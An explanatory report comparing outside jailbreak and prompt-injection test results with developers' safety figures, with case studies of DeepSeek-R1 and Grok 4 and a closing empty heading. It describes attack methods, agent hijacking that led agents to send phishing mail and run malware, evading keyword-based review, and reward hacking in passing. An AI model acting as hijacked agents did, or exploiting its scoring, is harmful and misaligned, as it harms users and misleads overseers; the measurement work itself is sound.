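# Outside Safety Tests That Contradict AI Developers' Published Figures

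## What developers report and what outside testers measure

When an AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (some developers call it a model card) that describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safety results. The misuse results show how reliably the model refuses harmful requests, such as for help with fraud or a weapon, and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. Security firms, academics, nonprofits and government bodies then test the same model, and some find failure rates many times higher than the developer's.

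When an outside safety test contradicts a developer's published figure, someone may have measured badly, or the two sides may have measured different things under the same name. The only way to find out is to look at how each side produced its number.

### How a safety figure comes about

A safety test starts with a list of harmful requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The main safety scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) are based on conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built this set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

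Test lists can also include harmless requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study and found that one was a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine would be scored as less safe, even though answering them may be acceptable.

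Next, the tester either sends the requests plainly or wraps each one in an attack, such as a role-play or an encoding. A static attack stays as first written, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the model's replies. Either kind may fit in a single message or run over a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for both. For the static test, attacker models wrote prompts to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says those models' lower scores are therefore expected. Some of the new model's lead comes from how the test was built.

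The tester also has to decide on a configuration. This includes the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), the amount of reasoning, the filters, and the means of access, which can be a consumer app, the interface that programmers use, or a downloaded copy.

Most systems pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it on another try. Whoever runs the test has to decide how many answers to collect and how long each can be. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that length alone changed the measured success of attacks by up to 30% under the word-matching checks that earlier studies used. A person or another model then decides which answers count as harmful, and two graders can disagree widely.

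Last, the result depends on which attacks the tester averages together. Over all the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues got unsafe answers 18.65% of the time, but role-play and template attacks alone averaged 35.7%. A developer and a critic could therefore honestly quote different figures for the same set of models.

### The rates

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | harmful requests the model declines ÷ harmful requests it receives |
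| Compliance rate, or answer rate | requests the model answers but should refuse ÷ requests it should refuse |
| Attack success rate | goals (or attempts) for which the attack gets a harmful answer ÷ goals (or attempts) in the test |
| Resilience gap | safe-answer rate on plain requests − safe-answer rate on the same requests under attack |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) uses the answer rate, over thousands of queries in several languages, with another model as the grader. A refusal rate of 99% and an answer rate of 1% would be the same result if every reply were either a clean refusal or a full answer. Many replies are neither. A model may decline and then help anyway, or agree cheerfully and supply nothing of use. OpenAI gets round this by scoring the share of replies without disallowed content, so that a harmless reply passes whether or not it is a refusal.

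A difference can also look larger or smaller depending on whether a writer quotes the success rate or the failure rate. In one of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. The success rate rose by less than four percentage points, but the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. When an outside result is described as "many times" worse than the developer's, the developer's failure rate may have been this small.

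Of the four, the resilience gap needs the most care to interpret. In the MLCommons benchmark, the models gave safe answers to 88.92% of plain requests and 81.35% of the same requests under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. But a model that answers half of all harmful requests, with or without an attack, has a gap of zero. Three of the eight models had negative gaps because they answered more safely under attack. Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell whether those models detected the attacks, failed to interpret the disguised requests, or benefited from grading errors.

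### One attempt or a hundred

An attack success rate of 40% is ambiguous without a unit. It may be the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer, or the share of requests judged successful, with one verdict per request. It may also be the share of requests that produced a harmful answer at least once in k attempts, which is much easier for an attacker to achieve.

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that attempts are independent of one another. The chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

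1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A developer who reports a 1% success rate per attempt and an outside tester who succeeds on 63% of requests within 100 attempts could therefore both be right about the same model.

Some authors use a stricter count. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual rule, which counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds, with one that requires all k attempts to succeed. For an attack that works half the time, ten independent attempts give a success rate of 99.9% under the usual rule and 0.1% under the strict one. The right rule depends on the threat, since a single success is enough to get a dangerous recipe, but a dependable service built on a jailbreak needs it to keep working.

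Developers sometimes publish the less flattering figure. For its adaptive attacks, OpenAI reports a worst-case defender success rate, which counts the model as passing only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts allowed. A model with a 1% chance of failure per attempt would score 99% with one attempt allowed and 37% with a hundred. The static results in the same card are the share of attacks refused.

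Researchers have also made misleading comparisons among their own attacks by allowing them different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for a well-known rival. The study gave its own attack 392 attempts at each request and the rival one. With 392 independent attempts, an attack that has a 1% chance of success each time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues then took a smaller Llama 2 model, one of the safest in another comparison, and asked it each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times at a high randomness setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, although some of the requests were dubious ones, such as those about dating apps.

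Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, saw the same effect with an ordinary randomness setting and no attack. They sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With a hundred answers per request, half of the requests produced at least one answer that their strictest automated grader counted as a success, and a rough check by hand put the share at 42%. Because the model is small and dates from 2023, the size of the effect is weak evidence about current products, but their measured success rates also depend on how many answers testers collect per request.

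Real attempts are not independent, though, and the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. One reason is that requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that out of a hundred requests, one always works and the other ninety-nine never do. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but after a hundred attempts at each request, the attacker has broken only 1% of them, not 63%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1), and by treating repeated attempts at one request separately from attempts at a stream of new ones.

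Prompt-injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the developer Anthropic, ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on the test conditions, according to figures VentureBeat took from the model's system card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The formula for independent attempts with equal chances of success would predict 79% after only eight. Injections probably succeeded early in some test scenarios and almost never in others. With safeguards on, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1%, and in a constrained coding environment it was zero.

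An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to decide what to try next, so later attempts may succeed more often than the first. A calculation based on the first attempt's success rate will then understate the danger.

### The layers between a model and its users

The developer of a consumer product trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then adds other safeguards around it. The system prompt can contain a refusal policy. Filters, usually smaller models, check inputs and outputs and can block either. The developer also monitors accounts and patterns of use, and can respond to misuse by restricting a user or patching a jailbreak.

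| Layer | Tester with downloaded weights | Tester on the programmers' interface | Tester in the consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Yes, unless the tester retrains the model | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | The tester's own, or none | Usually the tester's own, or none | The developer's |
| Input and output filters | None | Whichever the developer runs there | Yes |
| Account monitoring | None | Possibly, over longer use | Possibly, over longer use |

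System prompts and filters can each change the result. xAI found that a refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced the rate at which Grok 4 answered harmful queries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai app's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.806 on requests for sexual content, a weak result by the standards of its system card, but OpenAI adds a safeguard in the live product to stop graphic material from reaching users, so someone testing ChatGPT would presumably see fewer failures than the score implies.

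Of a developer's safeguards, monitoring is the one a short test is least likely to exercise. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists threat intelligence, a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report weaknesses) and rapid responses to new jailbreaks alongside its real-time filters. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as high risk. A researcher who tests a model for an afternoon on a new account may never trigger these measures, though a determined attacker might.

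Developers can switch the layers on and off, and they differ in which ones they leave on in their own tests. OpenAI tests the model without its production safeguards and says that its jailbreak section covers only one of the layers. Anthropic says that its evaluations include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. Outside evaluators with special access from a developer may also be able to test with the filters off. Most others test whichever version they can access. Academics working with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, test the bare model.

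A higher failure rate in outside tests is generally to be expected when the developer measured with a protective system prompt and the outside tester had none. The gap needs explaining if the developer measured the bare model and a tester using the finished app still finds more failures on comparable requests, because the app's extra layers of protection should have reduced them.

### Shared request sets

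Comparable requests are hard to come by. A developer's internal list is normally private, so an outsider cannot rerun the test behind the published figure. Public sets partly fill the hole, and a few of them turn up again and again:

- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, and a standard procedure for testing attacks against them.
- StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, has 313 forbidden requests in six categories and a grader that scores how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused.
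- AgentHarm, from Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, has 110 malicious tasks for AI agents (440 with variants) and gives credit for carrying a task through, so an agent that agrees and then bungles the job scores low.

Developers can train on a public test set, knowingly or not, so Andriushchenko and colleagues hold back 30% of their tasks. But outsiders can check the scores that developers report on public benchmarks. For example, xAI reports an AgentHarm answer rate of 0.14 for Grok 4 through the API, with no attack. Anyone with access to that version and xAI's system prompt could try to reproduce it.

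### Three relations between two figures

Two results contradict each other only if both sides measured the same quantity, which means they used the same sort of requests, the same attack or none, the same configuration and the same way of counting successes. If the results then differ by more than chance can explain, at least one of them is wrong. Chance differences can be large in small tests. Five failures in 50 requests are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and each figure must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. In a contradiction, the first condition is met but at least one figure fails the second, perhaps because of a grading error or because one side reported its configuration wrongly.

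In other cases, the developer and the outside tester measure different quantities under the same name. A refusal rate on plain requests and an attack success rate after a hundred adaptive attempts are both called "safety" figures, and both can be correct. Similarly, a model can refuse 99% of requests on the developer's own test and still have a universal jailbreak, a single reusable input that works on most harmful requests in a field. A red team, meaning people who attack a system to find its failures, may need days to discover one. The outside result is still new information for anyone who took the 99% as a promise about determined attackers. Whether the developer deserves blame depends on what the wording around the figure led readers to believe.

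Some outside figures have no developer figure to compare them with. OpenAI's static jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. A tester who ran the same kind of attack with requests about election fraud would find no number in that table to confirm or dispute. Such a result can be more useful because it covers a subject the developer's results leave out, but its reliability depends on the tester's own method, and a high failure rate is not evidence that the developer misreported anything.

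## DeepSeek-R1 and the safety figures that came after launch

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, meaning one that writes out intermediate steps before answering. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, and its training reportedly cost only about $6 million. Within two weeks, outsiders were publishing tests of how easily people could misuse it.

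DeepSeek published its own safety figures after the launch, in a revised version of its paper on the model, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The figures cannot date from the launch, because DeepSeek took some of them from a public leaderboard in April 2025. The first outside testers therefore had none of these figures to confirm or dispute.

The revised paper does show that R1 had some safety training before its release. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and used them to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. R1 learned from those scores in the last stage of its training. That stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the final 400 because it had found that a model trained on it for longer may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

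### Cisco's fifty requests

On 31 January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test in which R1 blocked none of the harmful requests. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) covered the result for Fortune and reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The team drew 50 requests at random from the 400 text requests in HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on each one. Cisco compares the algorithm with its earlier Tree of Attack with Pruning, which writes variants of a prompt and drops the unpromising ones, so the attack was probably adaptive. Software checked the replies for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. Cisco reports success per request but not the number of attempts per request, though the whole test cost less than $50.

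The researchers ran the same test on five other models. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the intervals are exact 95% intervals for samples of 50.

| Model | Requests broken, out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 86.3–99.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 73.3–94.2% |
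| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 49.2–77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 22.9–50.8% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 14.6–40.3% |

Press reports of Cisco's chart give different attack success rates for Claude. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm, but security experts claim* gives 26%. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36%, and SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts every model except R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%. ITPro's own details are more consistent with 36%. It reports that the attack on Claude succeeded on 87.5% of cybercrime requests and about 26% of the others. If 8 of the 50 requests concerned cybercrime, the attack succeeded on 7 of those and 11 of the other 42, for a total of 18, or 36%.

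Cisco's summary says that other leading models showed "at least partial resistance", and much of the press coverage compared R1's 100% with o1's 26%. But the full table shows that the attack also succeeded against GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on the great majority of requests.

A perfect score on 50 requests does not mean that the attack would work on every request in HarmBench. Suppose that it works on a share p of them. The chance of 50 successes in a random 50 is p^50, and the lower end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

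p^50 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

If R1 resisted about one attack in fourteen, all 50 attacks in a test like Cisco's would still succeed one time in forty.

The sample is also too small to rank R1 below Llama 3.1. If every model received the same 50 requests, the two models differed on only two of them, and two equally vulnerable models would split those differences one each only half the time. R1 and GPT-4o differed on seven requests, and R1 did worse on all seven. If those two models were equally vulnerable, all seven differences would favor the same model only once in 64 times, so R1 was probably easier to break with this attack than GPT-4o.

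These calculations account only for sampling error. They do not apply to other attacks or configurations, and Cisco does not specify whether it reached R1 through DeepSeek's service or ran the weights itself. Cisco set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word and results are easier to reproduce. DeepSeek avoids this setting in its own evaluations because it found that it makes reasoning models with long outputs repeat themselves more and score less consistently. It is unclear whether the setting also changes how often R1 refuses.

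Cisco doesn't report results for the same 50 requests without the attack. DeepSeek-R1 may have answered some of them without a jailbreak, in which case the 100% attack success rate overstates what the algorithm achieved.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". As ITPro pointed out, there was no direct evidence for this, and Llama 3.1 did almost as badly without DeepSeek's methods. Cisco also sells a product for testing AI models, and its post recommends that businesses use third-party guardrails. This commercial interest may have influenced which comparison the summary put first, but it is no reason to doubt the counts.

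### Three early academic tests

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) started testing R1 on 28 January, three days before Cisco published. They used 1,260 harmful prompts generated with their own software, three for every combination of 14 kinds of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. A prompt might contain slang or misspellings, or cite an expert to support the request. Such prompts are closer to what an ordinary user might type than to an algorithmically refined jailbreak.

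R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (11.98%) and OpenAI's o3-mini gave 15 (1.19%), a roughly tenfold difference. The comparison was uneven in two ways.

Arrieta and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 because the largest version did not fit on their hardware. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the smaller version as Meta's Llama 3.3 model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 training examples. Judging by the paper's description, it never went through the final training stage, in which R1 learned from safety scores. Its 12% figure is therefore weak evidence about the full R1.

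The team had early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme. OpenAI's filter rejected 565 of the prompts (44.8%) as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model. Arrieta and colleagues counted the rejections as safe and acknowledge that they were in effect testing OpenAI's whole system. Of the 695 prompts that got through, o3-mini answered 2.2% unsafely. The DeepSeek model ran on the team's own server with no filter.

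The same paper allows a fairer comparison. The team had earlier sent these prompts to GPT-4o, when OpenAI's interface did not have the filter. The automated grader marked 79 of GPT-4o's answers as unsafe, against 161 for the DeepSeek model, both before any check by hand. On those figures, the DeepSeek model was about twice as likely to give an unsafe answer, not ten times. All of these counts may be too low, because the grader was an old model, GPT-3.5, and the team did not review the answers it passed as safe.

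Two other academic papers examined both R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base but without the reasoning training. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's language models were robust against direct harmful questions but vulnerable to jailbreaks, and more prone to harmful output in English than in Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), by contrast, found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. It also found that jailbreaks written by R1 worked on R1 itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta.

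Both papers rate R1 as less safe than V3, although *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* claims only "some evidence" for this. It attributes R1's weakness to a lack of extensive safety training and suggests that training a model to reason may make it less safe.

### DeepSeek's risk control system

The safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* gives separate results for the model alone and for the model with what DeepSeek calls its risk control system, which runs on the company's official service. After each exchange, this system compares the user's question with a list of keywords that tend to come up in risky conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, which checks the answer against eleven safety standards. Depending on the verdict, the system may then retract the answer.

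V3 reviews only conversations that contain a word on the keyword list. A harmful question that avoided all of those words would presumably go unreviewed, although DeepSeek says it designed the list for comprehensive coverage.

People who download R1 do not get this system. DeepSeek recommends that developers who build services on the model set up a similar one, and it publishes the full review prompt.

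DeepSeek tested both arrangements on six public benchmarks. In the table, higher scores are safer, and figures in brackets are for the bare model. "Reasoning hidden" is DeepSeek's label for R1 without its intermediate steps shown.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, reasoning hidden | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Safety Tests | 97.5 | 98.0 | 95.3 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
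| BBQ | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 97.3 | 92.1 | 95.4 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 96.2 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| XSTest | 95.3 | 94.4 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 97.9 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 94.8 | 93.7 | 95.6 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| HarmBench | 89.3 (35.0) | 96.3 (58.0) | 96.0 (67.0) | 72.7 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| Average | 95.0 (85.9) | 96.0 (89.7) | 96.3 (91.5) | 92.2 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 95.3 |

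The first four rows come from HELM, an independent leaderboard at Stanford, and DeepSeek ran the last two benchmarks itself. Some of the benchmarks measure things other than whether a model refuses harmful requests. BBQ tests for social bias, and XSTest also penalises a model for refusing legitimate questions.

Bare R1's average is lower than GPT-4o's entirely because of HarmBench, where bare R1 scored 35.0 and GPT-4o scored 72.7. Both models average 96.1 on the other five benchmarks. HarmBench is the only benchmark with a separate score for the bare model.

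DeepSeek attributes the low score to intellectual property, because R1 would supply song lyrics when asked. But copyright requests make up only a quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests, so they can explain less than half of a 65% failure rate unless DeepSeek used a selection heavy in them. R1's visible reasoning also seems to have lowered the score, since the bare score rose to 58.0 with the reasoning hidden.

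The same model scored 97.5 on one list of harmful requests and 35.0 on another, so using different lists could easily have been enough to produce different verdicts in the two academic papers on how R1 handles plain requests.

DeepSeek also wrote a test of 1,120 questions, with 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 topics and an English translation of each question. A later version of GPT-4o graded the answers, and DeepSeek reports that its grades matched those of human graders on more than 95% of a sample. Bare R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, GPT-4o to 22.0%, and R1 with risk control to 8.5%. In a version of the test in 50 languages, bare R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points and GPT-4o 75.2%. These results support DeepSeek's conclusion that the bare model has a "moderate" level of safety, comparable to that of GPT-4o from May 2024. Bare R1's 25.2% failure rate on these plain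 questions is also about twice the 12% that Arrieta and colleagues measured on the smaller model.

### DeepSeek's jailbreak test

DeepSeek used a static attack for its jailbreak test. It assembled 2,232 jailbreak templates and attached them at random to questions from its own set.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
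| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, bare | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, bare | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Bare R1 has a resilience gap of 60.7 percentage points, more than three times that of any other model in the table. DeepSeek says open models suffer more from jailbreaks because local copies have no risk control system. But bare V3 also lacks one, and its unsafe rate under attack was 36.4%. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, did slightly better than GPT-4o. R1 and V3 share a base model, so the difference between them must come mostly from later training, as the two academic papers suggested.

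With risk control, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain questions, possibly because the jailbreak templates contain many of the listed keywords and so trigger more reviews. Risk control also raised the refusal rate on plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%, though DeepSeek would rather the model explain the risk than flatly refuse.

The 4.3% applies to templates that DeepSeek fixed in advance. An attacker who learned to phrase questions around the keyword list might do much better, and DeepSeek does not report testing this. We also can't assume that every later product is as well protected, because *Security Stress Test* describes a public jailbreak that worked every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's official interface.

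### Whether Cisco and DeepSeek disagree

Cisco's result for GPT-4o makes its R1 result easier to reconcile with DeepSeek's description of the bare model as moderately safe. DeepSeek chose GPT-4o as its point of comparison, and GPT-4o failed on 86% of Cisco's requests, so a model about as safe as GPT-4o would be expected to fail most of the test. DeepSeek's description is harder to believe if R1's 100% failure rate is compared only with o1's 26%.

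The comparison with GPT-4o holds only for plain questions. In DeepSeek's jailbreak table, bare R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time and GPT-4o 30.4%. Cisco's test could not have shown a gap of that size, because its attack worked on GPT-4o for all but seven requests, which left R1 little room to do worse. DeepSeek and Cisco therefore agree about how bare R1 behaves under attack, and the contradiction is between DeepSeek's summary and its own table.

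In DeepSeek's defence, its figures for other companies' models include the effect of any filters those companies apply, so the table compares R1 without safeguards to GPT-4o with them. OpenAI's filters may account for some of the 55-point gap.

DeepSeek's figure for the protected service is harder to reconcile with Cisco's. If Cisco ran the weights, or used a host without filters, its 100% has no bearing on the 4.3%. If Cisco tested DeepSeek's service with risk control switched on, either its attack got past the risk control or the risk control was weaker in January than when DeepSeek measured it.

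### The US government's test of downloaded models

On 30 September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a larger study. The study compared the original R1, the updated R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, yet it responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique. The US reference models responded to 8%.

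TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the US models. NIST's 94% is just below the DeepSeek range, so the two accounts probably summarise different parts of the results.

TechRepublic also reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights rather than through the developers' interfaces. That is possible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, whose weights are public. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4, so CAISI presumably used an interface for those models, and the developers' filters may have helped them. This makes gpt-oss the fairest comparison for DeepSeek. If the 5–12% range includes gpt-oss, then an open-weight model can resist this kind of jailbreak without such filters, and releasing weights does not by itself explain DeepSeek's result.

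CAISI's test was the right one for a company that downloads R1-0528 and builds a customer service bot on it. The company gets the model without added filters, and anyone who chats with the bot can try a well-known jailbreak. The same is true of cloud platforms that offer DeepSeek's models, unless they add filters. These companies and platforms matter more as the models spread, and downloads of DeepSeek models have grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025, according to NIST.

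If the risk control system in DeepSeek's own app works as the company describes, the app will give harmful answers far less often than CAISI found, at least in response to familiar jailbreaks.

*DeepSeek-R1* warns that further training can compromise the model's built-in protections. A criminal with a private copy who retrained it this way would not need a jailbreak, so even the 94% figure would not matter. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a later Chinese open-weight model that appeared more robust, CAISI notes that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreak prompts.

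CAISI also tested agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the leading US models, according to NIST. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

A ratio of 12 could mean 60% against 5%, or 6% against 0.5%, and the practical danger would be very different. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives actual rates for one set of tests, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model produced them in none.

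DeepSeek's safety report covers conversations and has no comparable hijacking test. The same paper says that the original R1 could not use tools such as search engines. DeepSeek's figures gave people building agents on R1-0528 no information about the risk of hijacking.

The study had a political purpose as well as a technical one. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI therefore had reason to look for weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and a reader might fairly want confirmation from a source with the opposite interest. DeepSeek has provided it for jailbreaks, since its own test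 found that the original R1 without risk control gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time.

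## Grok 4 with and without a system prompt

As with DeepSeek-R1, outsiders published safety results for Grok 4 before its developer did. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the model on 9 July 2025 and its model card on 20 August. In the six weeks between, security firms reported attacks that worked from 30% to more than 99% of the time. xAI then reported that Grok 4 answers about 1% of harmful requests or less, even under attack. The system prompt explains much, but not all, of the difference.

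### Launch without a safety report

Shortly before Grok 4 launched, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, which gave people reason to ask how xAI had tested the new model. In *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that the company did not answer questions about whether a system card existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers had promised to be transparent about their risk assessments.

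Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He wrote on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. Such evaluations measure what a model can do, like troubleshooting a virology experiment, and xAI later said it removes safeguards when running them. Even full results would therefore not have shown how often Grok 4 refuses harmful requests.

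*xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier, informal test. On 10 and 11 July, its author asked Grok 4 for instructions for making chemical weapons and illegal drugs, using no jailbreak beyond a weak claim of educational purpose, and the model gave them. By 15 July xAI had added keyword filters, which did not stop the methods in the post. The author picked these examples by hand, so they don't yield a failure rate. But the tests appear to have used the subscription app, where xAI supplies the system prompt. If so, having a system prompt was not enough to prevent these answers, and the prompt's content mattered.

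### SplxAI's three configurations

SplxAI sells automated red-teaming and a tool that rewrites system prompts to make them harder to subvert. For *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?*, published on 14 July 2025, it ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on Grok 4 with no system prompt, with a basic prompt for a finance chatbot, and with a version of that prompt hardened by its tool. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with no system prompt.

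| Configuration | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, no system prompt | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic prompt | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened prompt | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

Higher scores are better. SplxAI calls one of the business scores a pass rate, so the scores are presumably percentages of attacks the model withstood.

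Press coverage concentrated on the top two rows. GPT-4o's safety score is 43 times Grok 4's, but both models failed most of the time, GPT-4o at a rate of 82% and Grok 4 at 99.6%. Although Grok 4 did worse, by this test nobody should have deployed either model without a system prompt.

The test is more useful as an experiment on configuration. Adding a basic system prompt to the same model cut its safety failure rate from 99.58% to 1.19%. The prompt raised the safety score by 98 points, while the two models tested without a system prompt differed by under 18 points.

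SplxAI did not report results for GPT-4o with the basic prompt, so we can't tell whether Grok 4 would still trail it if both had that prompt. It is also unclear why the prompt worked so well. A chatbot told to stick to finance may refuse a request for bomb-making instructions simply because the request is off topic, and a general assistant couldn't refuse on those grounds.

The hardened scores are weaker evidence. SplxAI's tool uses the attacks that got through to rewrite the prompt, then retests until the model resists the original attacks. A score of 100% on those attacks is close to guaranteed, and it is little indication of how the model would handle attacks the tool has never seen. Most of the improvement came from the basic prompt, which a customer could write without buying anything.

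SplxAI compares Grok 4 without a system prompt to hobbyist scripts and misconfigured developer keys, and Grok 4 with the basic prompt to a standard production chatbot. So the 0.42% reflects careless use of Grok 4 more than typical commercial use. Careless use was still possible, and CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* summed the model up as "bring your own security". xAI announced on the day of SplxAI's report that federal agencies would be able to buy Grok.

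### NeuralTrust, Holistic AI and Microsoft

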